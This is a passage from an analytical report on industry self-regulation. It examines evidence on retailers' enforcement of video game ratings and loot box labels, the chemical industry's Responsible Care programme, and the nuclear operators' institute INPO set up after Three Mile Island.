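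The dates only partly fit Vance's account. When the council began in 2006, the share of successful purchases had already fallen from 85% to 42%. By then half of cashiers were asking teenagers their age, up from 15% in 2000, and 44% of shops displayed information about ratings, up from 12%. That first improvement must have had another cause, possibly the FTC's published results or a new threat of legislation. In 2005 California passed a law that banned the sale of violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000, and a bill in Congress would have penalised shops throughout the country.

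The FTC also tested film and music sellers, which helps to separate these explanations. In 2007 it found that game retailers had made significant progress while film and music retailers had not kept up, so publicity alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Game retailers had more to fear from legislators than record shops did, because California's law singled out games, and they also had the council and its till prompts. The evidence can't show how much the legislative threat and the council each contributed, and the threat may well be why the chains joined the council.

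The low cost of compliance also helped. Adults took part in 83% of game purchases, according to FTC research that Vance cited, so a shop that turned away unaccompanied teenagers lost few sales. Checking a birth date costs almost nothing at a till that already prompts for one. A few chains dominated the business, so the FTC could test each of them and publish the results by name. Toys "R" Us, the worst performer in 2009, sold to 44% of the test shoppers that year and 10% in the next test. The later test included only 31 attempts, so chance could explain some of that improvement, but hardly all of it.

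### After the threat of a sales ban had gone

The game industry sued over California's law, and lower courts blocked it before it took effect. On June 27, 2011, the US Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association. According to Corn-Revere (2011), in *Supreme Court Affirms Invalidation of California Restrictions on Violent Video Games*, the ruling confirmed that the First Amendment fully protects games and barred legislatures from creating new categories of unprotected speech. This gives some support to the publishers who, in 1994, thought the senators' threat was empty and wanted to defy it.

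The voluntary ratings helped the industry defeat California's law in the U.S. Supreme Court. The state had argued that parents needed help keeping violent games from their children, and the Court replied that the industry's system already met that need "to a large extent". In the preemption model, voluntary restraint prevents a law from passing, but here the law passed and the ratings became evidence against it.

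A state ban on sales was now very unlikely, but the FTC's next test, from April to June 2012, found no sign that retailers had relaxed their enforcement. Teenagers were able to buy an M-rated game in 13% of attempts, the same as before the ruling. Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy one, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them.

The 2010–11 test involved 278 attempts to buy games, a sample small enough that a measured rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 17%. If the 2012 sample was similar, sales to minors could have risen by four or five percentage points without the test detecting it. The 2012 result does rule out a return to 2003 levels. But the 2012 test came less than a year after the ruling, and the FTC was still sending in shoppers, so the chains could still expect bad publicity if they sold to minors. The test therefore shows that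 compliance continued after one threat was removed, but not whether it continued once the government stopped checking.

There are reasons to expect it lasted. A till prompt keeps working until someone removes it, whereas staff have to remember a promise. Ratings also helped the industry for reasons unrelated to any law. A Sony lawyer told Harris that the company required ESRB ratings for games on its first console partly because it wanted games with more adult content and needed to reassure families. Retailers had a similar motive. GamesBeat's *FTC mystery shopper audits 2000-2013* argues that ratings and their enforcement let shops stock a range of games without constant criticism.

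The public evidence ends with the FTC shopper test announced in 2013. The ESRB's chronology of its own history runs to 2026 and lists no later FTC test. The board states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Retail Council members still conduct regular audits, but the result it quotes is the FTC's 2012 finding that shops stop 87% of children.

Meanwhile, much of the trade moved online. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) reports that its staff tried to buy M-rated games from six retailers' websites with gift cards, which a teenager can get for cash, and all six sites allowed it. Three asked buyers to certify their age, but nothing stopped a child from lying. At that time, the ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

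Downloads also changed how the ESRB works. It assigned slightly under 1,300 ratings in 2002 and almost 320,000 in the year to October 2022, Vance told Axios. Raters could not watch videos of that many games, so developers of download-only games now answer a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a body that the ESRB and its foreign counterparts founded, and software generates the rating at once. The ESRB may later check the rating and correct it. This is close to the self-rating that the senators disliked in 1994, though with checks added. Apple and Valve, which runs the largest shop for PC games, did not use the system in 2022. Even if the chains still turn away seven teenagers in eight, they now sell a smaller share of the games that teenagers can get.

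The FTC's tests measure whether shops follow their own policies, not whether children play fewer violent games or whether playing them does any harm. A fourteen-year-old turned away by a cashier can borrow the game from a friend or ask a parent, and in a 2006 survey that Vance cited, 41% of parents said they sometimes let their children play M-rated games. Ratings may even have increased the amount of violence on sale. Nintendo had taken the blood out of the first Mortal Kombat, but in September 1994 it released the sequel with all of its gore and a makeshift label for ages 17 and over.

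### The loot box label

The ESRB later adopted a much weaker measure for *loot boxes*, which are in-game purchases whose contents the buyer discovers only after paying, such as a pack of random football players. Critics compare loot boxes with gambling and worry that children will overspend on them. Many countries were considering regulation, and one unsuccessful US bill would have required a bright red warning about "gambling-like mechanics". In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a milder label that reads "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The label does not affect a game's age rating, so it can appear on a game that PEGI considers suitable for three-year-olds.

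*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) tested whether loot box labels appeared where they should. The two boards define loot boxes almost identically, so if one labels a game, the other should too. Xiao found 66 games that both boards had rated and at least one had labelled. Of these, 40 (60.6%) lacked one of the labels, and in 35 of those 40 the missing label was the ESRB's.

Most of the mismatches can be explained by the boards' different policies on older games. The ESRB applied the label only to games it rated after the announcement, while PEGI wrote to publishers twice a year and invited them to add it to older games. In the FIFA football series, PEGI labelled every edition from FIFA 15 onwards, while the ESRB began with FIFA 21. Xiao asked both boards to explain each case, then excluded the older games, the false alarms and one game that had no loot boxes in Europe. That left 31 games that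 both boards had a fair chance to label. They disagreed on five (16.1%), and Xiao blamed the ESRB for four of these and PEGI for one.

The fairer figure better measures the boards' accuracy, and the larger one is closer to what a parent in a shop would experience. Neither includes games that both boards missed. The ESRB's four failures included Genshin Impact, one of the highest-earning games in the world, which sells its characters through loot boxes. It went without the ESRB's label for more than two years. Its publisher hadn't disclosed the loot boxes, and the ESRB told Xiao that its testing after release had "largely focused" on content that might affect an age rating or a content description. The ESRB accepted that this was a mistake and corrected it, but it denied fault in the other three cases, where it had copied an old rating onto a new release. PEGI admitted its one error and promised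 to change its procedure.

Xiao's second study covered Google's app store, where the IARC questionnaire determines the label. He randomly selected 100 games from a list of 173 popular mobile games with loot boxes, compiled from earlier research. In January 2023, 29 of them displayed the label. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found that all still sold loot boxes.

The IARC, whose chair was also president of the ESRB, replied that the label had reached Google's store only in February 2022 and that games rated before then did not need it. It accepted that three games were wrongly unlabelled by that standard. Xiao objected that the IARC had never made this exemption public, and he quickly found 11 unlabelled games released after February 2022. The IARC said that developers had applied for ratings for many of them before then, which outsiders can't check. The sample consisted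 of older, well-known games, so the 71% figure is not an estimate for new releases, but it does describe games that many children were playing at the time.

Xiao sent the IARC a list of 84 games without the loot box label, including 13 from a further search. By the end of January, the IARC had told him that five did not need the label and that it had added it to the other 79, whatever their age. Xiao checked a few days later and found the label on 77 of them. Correcting the labels had evidently been easy, but nobody had done it until an outsider reported the omissions. The ESRB also told him that it had never received a complaint about a missing loot box label. Both boards can fine publishers for failing to disclose content, the ESRB up to $1 million and PEGI up to €500,000, but Xiao could not learn whether either would do so.

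The boards suggested that shops with fewer games would do better. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (Xiao, 2023) reports that 89.1% of games with loot boxes carried the label in Microsoft's store, 70.3% in Sony's, 54.2% in Nintendo's and 7.1% in the Epic Games Store. All but Epic's beat Google's 29%, but none reached Xiao's pass mark of 95%. Some of the companies' omissions were corrected after the study. Nintendo decides which games can appear on its console and has insisted on age ratings for decades, so its result suggests that a company's control over a market helps only if the company checks for the label in question.

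The same organisations ran both measures, so differences in expertise or in the power to fine can't explain the contrast between them. The loot box label had no equivalent of the FTC's repeated tests, and a game missing its label could still be sold in shops. The publishers who had to disclose loot boxes also earned money from them, while shops that refused to sell to teenagers lost few sales.

Xiao measured whether games carried the label for random purchases, but not whether it reduced spending. He cites experiments by Garrett and colleagues, who concluded that such labels do not adequately warn consumers of the risks. A parent who sees the label learns that the game contains random purchases, but not where they are or how to turn them off.

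A law would not necessarily have done better. Apple requires games in its store to disclose the odds of winning each item in a loot box, and an earlier study by Xiao and colleagues found that 64% of the top-earning iPhone games with loot boxes in Britain did so. In mainland China, where the law requires disclosure, the figure was 95.6%. But Belgium used its gambling law to ban paid loot boxes, and Xiao reports that compliance there was also poor. Some companies obeyed four years late, and only after researchers and journalists had exposed them.

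## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is the environmental and safety code that the main US chemical trade association adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Nobody can quickly test how safe a chemical company is, so the evidence on the code comes from years of records on emissions, accidents and share prices. Most of it suggests that the code improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct, though accidents may be an exception.

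Between 1980 and 1990, favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%, according to polls that King and Lenox cite. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even where it posed no danger to the public. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Voluntary Codes*, describe the same loss of trust in Canada, where it led to demands for stricter regulation.

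Sulphuric acid producers founded the US chemical industry's trade association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful government rules. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, was called the Chemical Manufacturers Association when its members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, write that it created the programme both to improve public perception and because it anticipated stricter regulation after Bhopal and a later leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a harsher account by Givel, who used previously confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

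If Responsible Care was meant to forestall regulation, it largely failed. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. These figures don't show whether the laws would have been stricter or arrived sooner without Responsible Care.

### What members had to do

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. It began with ten principles, such as responding to the concerns of local communities, reporting hazards promptly and considering safety when planning new products. Six codes then set out more than 100 management practices covering relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

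These were input standards. A company had to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but it chose its own targets and how to meet them. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association assured companies in one publication that they could "move at the pace that's right for them" as long as they reported continued progress.

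The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none for this in the first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law restricts the penalties that companies can impose on their rivals. In the late 1990s it began to contact members that were making slow progress and offer them help.

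Outsiders had trouble checking even the parts of the programme that members were supposed to make public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a US advocacy organisation, telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about their environmental, health and safety policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. By then the association had introduced a review by industry peers, but it was optional and did not check whether companies were obeying the law.

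### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount of each that a company could spill before it had to take emergency action. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

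Members of Responsible Care polluted more than non-members from the start. Firms were more likely to belong if their plants emitted more than others of similar size in the same line of business, or if they worked in the most polluting lines. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, though these firms may also have joined because they needed more help. Firms that joined after 1990 resembled existing members, so there was no sign of polluters rushing to join for protection.

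King and Lenox then tested whether members were catching up by measuring how each firm's emissions changed from year to year relative to similar firms. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by 0.8.

It was no longer significant in a *fixed-effects model*, a before-and-after comparison that relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Those firms' performance did not seem to change much.

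Another test used total emissions and included the years before the programme began, to compare every member before and after. From 1990 onwards, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. In this test, the gap remained significant even with fixed effects. This is the study's best evidence that members fell behind, but total emissions also depend on how much a firm produces, so faster growth among members could explain part of the gap.

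King and Lenox still describe the evidence that membership slowed improvement as weak, and claim only that the programme did not speed it up. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Plants in the same official category can also make quite different products. The models explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in firms' relative improvement, partly because emissions tend to stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment. But all four estimates of members' relative improvement were negative, which would be unlikely if the programme worked well.

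Over the same years, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A typical member could therefore truthfully announce large cuts while doing no better than a company outside the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted some of the data behind these results. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the annual change in production that plants reported. Companies reported this figure so inconsistently that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the number of employees instead, and corrected for self-selection with instrumental variables.

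In published results from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to roughly four years of normal progress.

The size of that effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, with a smaller sample, membership raised the intensity of air pollution by 7% to 9% in some specifications and had no significant effect in others. The same version found that firms with harder pollution problems were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. The estimates still showed no benefit after correcting for this.

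Moral hazard could explain an increase, but neither pair of researchers observed managers reducing their efforts after joining. It is safer to conclude that the pollution code failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

The codes also covered safety, where the same two economists found a much more favourable result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

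The raw figures, by contrast, show a higher accident rate at members' plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran count 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, and non-members had 1.12. If members ran more dangerous plants, however, they might have had even more accidents outside the programme, so the researchers had to estimate how many they would have had without it.

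The instrument for membership was the share of a firm's toxic releases that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms had to cut these pollutants anyway, so a firm that released a lot of them could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and "may as well join". Equipment that cuts air pollution doesn't prevent accidents such as falls, so the share should affect accidents only through membership.

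The model produced these rates for members' plants:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Recorded | Modelled, in the programme | Modelled, outside the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches related to the codes | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |

The last column can't be right, because the model predicts more accidents involving chemical processes or the codes than serious accidents of all kinds, which include them. The predicted total of 4.31 is also nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

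There is also a problem with the instrument. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, used the same share of hazardous pollutants to predict membership in a later period. They found that firms with a higher share were less likely to belong, the reverse of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's result. Firms' reasons for joining may have changed, but the argument for the instrument depends on firms with a higher share being more likely to belong.

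Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried *propensity score matching*, which compares each member's plant with non-members' plants that were about as likely to belong, based on their measured characteristics. This lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year. Adding that to the recorded rate of 1.59 gives an expected rate of 2.25 without the programme, which implies a reduction of a little under a third. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, but this result is much easier to believe than a 69% reduction. The smaller reduction would still be worthwhile, as the researchers estimate that it would save $180 million a year.

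A programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution, because the two cost companies different amounts. Cutting emissions usually means redesigning a process or buying equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might gain little from doing it. Accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some of them just by being more attentive. Workers also have an obvious interest in helping to prevent them.

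Responsible Care was well suited to directing managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual report and attend regional meetings where leading companies pressured the laggards, and plants had to audit their own safety. Shops likewise started refusing to sell violent games to teenagers when they had little to lose by refusing and head office was checking.

The safety benefit may not have lasted, however. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme worked only in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. Catching up would benefit the public, but it would produce the same result in this comparison as members becoming careless again.

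### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company affected other companies' share prices, which studies of emissions and accidents do not measure. After Bhopal but before Responsible Care, an average accident lowered those prices by 1.1%. Once the programme existed, the effect was negligible.

The improvement came almost entirely because accidents at members' plants did much less damage to other companies than before. Members and non-members benefited equally, so a company could easily benefit without joining, but larger companies joined anyway and kept paying for the programme.

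Barnett and King think that communication with the public is the most likely explanation. The first code required companies to tell their neighbours about risks, and members gave thousands of plant tours. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved an emergency centre that connected rescue workers with experts on the chemicals involved. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, but added that no plant could be safe all the time.

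If people already know that a plant can have accidents, and have met the staff who deal with them, an accident gives them less reason to suspect every other plant. But the researchers measured share prices, not communication, so they could not show that tours and advertising caused the change. They also tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster added little to the explanation. Investors may also have been reacting to a real improvement in safety, if the more favourable accident estimates are right.

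The result helps explain why the industry kept a programme that did not reduce its pollution. Barnett and King argue that scholars who called Responsible Care a failure may have misunderstood its function, which was to reduce the threat of sanctions against the whole industry, and on that view it succeeded. For people living downwind, though, a code that reassured investors without reducing emissions was cosmetic, except where its communication rules gave them information they could use.

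### Whether outside auditors made a difference

King and Lenox suspected that the programme failed because nobody who was both informed and independent could punish companies for ignoring it. They proposed that industry codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could include regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient or to use penalties against a rival, and informed ones can find out what individual companies are doing. King and Lenox based the idea partly on a contrast with nuclear operators, whose own safety body could rely on a federal regulator, so it was a hypothesis drawn from very few cases.

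By 1998, chemical industry leaders were publicly calling Responsible Care's performance disappointing. Barnett and King report that the programme's leadership later changed, partly because of research suggesting that the programme had not reduced members' pollution, and that the association disciplined some members for lax behaviour. Vidovic and colleagues add that the programme had lost support outside the industry and that companies were starting to distance themselves from it.

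In 2002 the association approved mandatory third-party certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They checked that the company had a management system for setting environmental and safety goals, assessing its progress and correcting problems. They did not require it to meet any particular limit on emissions or accidents.

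Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the programme began requiring third-party certification. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Both results held after correction for self-selection.

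The accident study could easily have missed a large effect. An earlier version, from 2014, covered 1,460 plants over 16 years but only 150 serious accidents. Li and colleagues estimated in that version that certification raised a plant's annual risk of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.44 points to a rise of about 0.62. Members' average risk was 0.81% a year, so certification could have halved it or raised it by three-quarters. The published version has about half as many observations, so it is unlikely to be much more precise.

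Emissions are easier to study because plants report them every year, but the result depends on how researchers measure the change. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues found that members' average air emissions fell from about 190,000 pounds a year before certification to 120,000 afterwards, while non-members' fell from 98,000 to 80,000. A few very large plants dominate these averages, which make certification look successful. Measured by proportional changes, which give a small plant as much weight as a large one, emissions fell by roughly half in both groups.

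Some results in the draft also suggested that certification took time to work. Members' emissions fell faster than non-members' in 2009 and 2010, relative to the first year of certification. But a recession was disrupting production in those years and may have affected the two groups differently. The 2019 study included both years and still found no average effect, but it could not show whether a benefit appeared after 2010.

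Some effects of certification would not appear in comparisons like these. Companies had known since 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the change in 2005 look smaller. Some companies didn't need to be certified until 2007, but the researchers counted them as part of the new system from the start. Certification may also have driven out companies that expected to fail. The 2014 version of the accident study dropped companies that left the association between 2001 and 2005, so its results could not reflect any improvement from losing the worst members.

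Li and colleagues had to guess when those companies left because, they write, the association refused to provide membership records for 2002 to 2004 despite repeated phone calls and e-mails. They assumed that any firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

Despite these gaps, the studies make it unlikely that certification transformed the programme. They are weaker evidence against the "informed outsiders" hypothesis. The auditors were outsiders, but they examined management systems, and a company could have an excellent system for setting goals while choosing modest ones. Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends could therefore persist even if the audit was honest. King and Lenox had also imagined outsiders who could penalise poor performance, whereas an auditor could only withhold a certificate.

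By 2005 certification could also add less, because the law already required most of what the programme had originally asked for, from members and non-members alike. If both groups were obeying the law, the auditors would mostly have been confirming work that non-members also had to do.

### The programme today

Responsible Care has spread to about 60 countries, and other industries have imitated it. In the United States, its written requirements are stricter than they were in 1989. The association added a security code in 2002 and approved new codes on process safety and product safety in 2012. Membership still requires outside audits.

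More than 150 companies took part in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. The council reported that certain emissions and the rate of employee injury and illness had fallen. It said it was continuing to "raise the bar of performance" for its members.

These may be real improvements, but crediting them to the programme would again require a comparison with similar companies outside it.

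## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards and check that its members met them. INPO sends inspectors into each plant, grades it, and shows the grades to the heads of all the other companies, whereas Responsible Care let chemical companies assess their own progress.

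The operators feared both the government and each other. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that US reactors had run for a combined 400 years without a major accident before Three Mile Island. After the accident, utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants. A presidential commission recommended strict new federal standards and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO was not a typical preemptive commitment, because stricter rules were coming anyway and the operators could at best hope to influence how strict they would be.

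In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe the industry before and after the accident. He found that before it, safety practices were appalling and utilities had little to do with one another. Afterwards, executives realised that the worst-run plant in the country could put the best-run one out of business.

This shared interest sometimes worked against openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts.

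### Inspectors, grades and insurance

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had roughly 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks reviewing its findings. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

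INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO recognizes only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

A poor grade also makes insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power. It looks at INPO's grades at least once a year and charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

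Operators already had liability cover from another insurer before Three Mile Island, but it was not enough to prevent the accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), however, is owned by its policyholders, so one utility's carelessness costs the others money, which gives them a reason to insist on inspections.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its assessments from the public. It meets with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

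### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much this private pressure could achieve. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The letter is now public because the company's president sent a copy to the NRC at INPO's request (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, a year later, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately in April 1986. In one warning, quoted by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, he said that the staff's performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need". The NRC fined the company $200,000 that June for operators' errors, and the NRC's chairman met the chief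 executive in November. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the grade to 4.

The company had meanwhile hired six General Electric engineers to make its control-room crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty, complained to management without result, and then told the NRC. The agency received a tip on March 24, 1987, according to an NRC notice, and ordered the plant to shut down a week later. In interviews that INPO read afterwards, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

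Pate's letter and the NRC's notice both attribute the Peach Bottom shutdown to reports of sleeping operators, while the Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting it. The commission also writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after receiving one.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the company's request, it assembled five industry advisers to help with the recovery. The company gave the NRC its recovery plan in August 1987 without properly consulting the advisers. INPO told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would probably not last because head office had not changed. The NRC also rejected the company's claim that the problems lay mainly with the plant's staff.

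INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. When the INPO team presented the results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his letter, Pate listed 31 events and called the crews' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, 1988, and resigned on February 3, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019). A new chairman and chief executive later presented the company's progress to the NRC.

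The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also fined 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first civil penalties on individual operators. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, but the second reactor stayed shut until December.

INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings, visits and grades did not change the company. The executives left only after the government had closed the plant and INPO had taken its criticism to the board, the insurer and the regulator. The episode also did not fix every problem at Peach Bottom. In 2007 the NRC received allegations that security guards there routinely slept on duty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

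### Whether INPO made plants safer

In 1980 US reactors averaged 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about a year), according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. By 1995 the rate had fallen almost 90%, to less than one a year, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Between 1980 and 1997, the share of their maximum output that plants could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points, to 81.6%.

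*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that sudden shutdowns, or *scrams*, put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. But operators can reduce the number of scrams in dangerous ways, for example by keeping a troubled reactor running. In 1989 INPO's president warned the NRC that too much attention to such figures could encourage unsafe practices.

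The improvement is large, but it's hard to tell how much of it INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. Foreign reactors are a poor comparison group because operators around the world founded a similar association after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and it shares safety lessons with INPO.

According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC also imposed tougher operating standards, which frustrated utilities because they thought the detailed rules distracted them from more important hazards. INPO and the tougher rules both followed the same accident, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. The NRC was not uniformly strict, however. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at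 least 62 plants.

Reactors may also have improved with age. A new plant often has faulty parts and an inexperienced crew, and it shuts down less often once the parts are fixed and the crew gains experience. Because utilities cancelled so many projects, fewer new reactors came online to raise the average scram rate. Some of the decline in scrams would therefore probably have happened without INPO or new rules.

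Electricity market reform is a weaker explanation for the fall in scrams. About half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that had to compete. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that stayed with their utilities, and found that safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The sales also began in the late 1990s, after most of the fall in scrams had occurred.

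These figures are weak evidence about the rarest and worst accidents. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. The previous autumn, NRC inspectors had prepared an order to close the plant for inspection, but senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the owner financially, according to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. INPO, which had been inspecting US plants for about two decades by then, had not prevented the damage either.

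The statistics are good evidence that utilities learned to run their plants better, but only modest evidence that INPO was the reason. The way INPO works is a stronger argument for its influence. It gives competent inspectors access to the plant, and it gives other utilities the information and motive to pressure a poor performer. Managers also have a commercial reason to listen, since an INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million.

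### The regulator in the background

Rees calls INPO's approach communitarian regulation because it relies on the industry's shared standards and the opinion of peers. But he and Neil Gunningham argued in 1997 that the approach survives only while the industry faces a threat of more regulation. Unlike the NRC, INPO cannot close a plant or revoke its licence, and Wallace recalls that members challenged its authority throughout its first five years. This difference in powers underlies King and Lenox's "informed outsiders" hypothesis about the chemical industry.

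Peach Bottom fits Rees's argument well. The argument is also compatible with Davis-Besse and POGO's complaints, which suggest that the regulator was often lenient, because the threat of regulation can work without strict daily enforcement as long as executives believe the NRC will act when INPO reports that a company is beyond persuading.

The NRC also benefits from INPO. INPO borrows experts from its members and pays its roughly 400 employees competitively, while a government agency struggles to match industry salaries. The NRC has effectively delegated some oversight of training to INPO.

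Critics object to the secrecy. In January 1986 people living near Peach Bottom had no way to know that the industry's inspectors had just given the plant their lowest grade. Secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether poor grades predict later trouble. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality, tough language and numerical grades among the reasons INPO works. Executives will probably accept harsher criticism, and admit more, if it stays private. But this is a stronger reason to keep the discussions confidential than to withhold the grades permanently.

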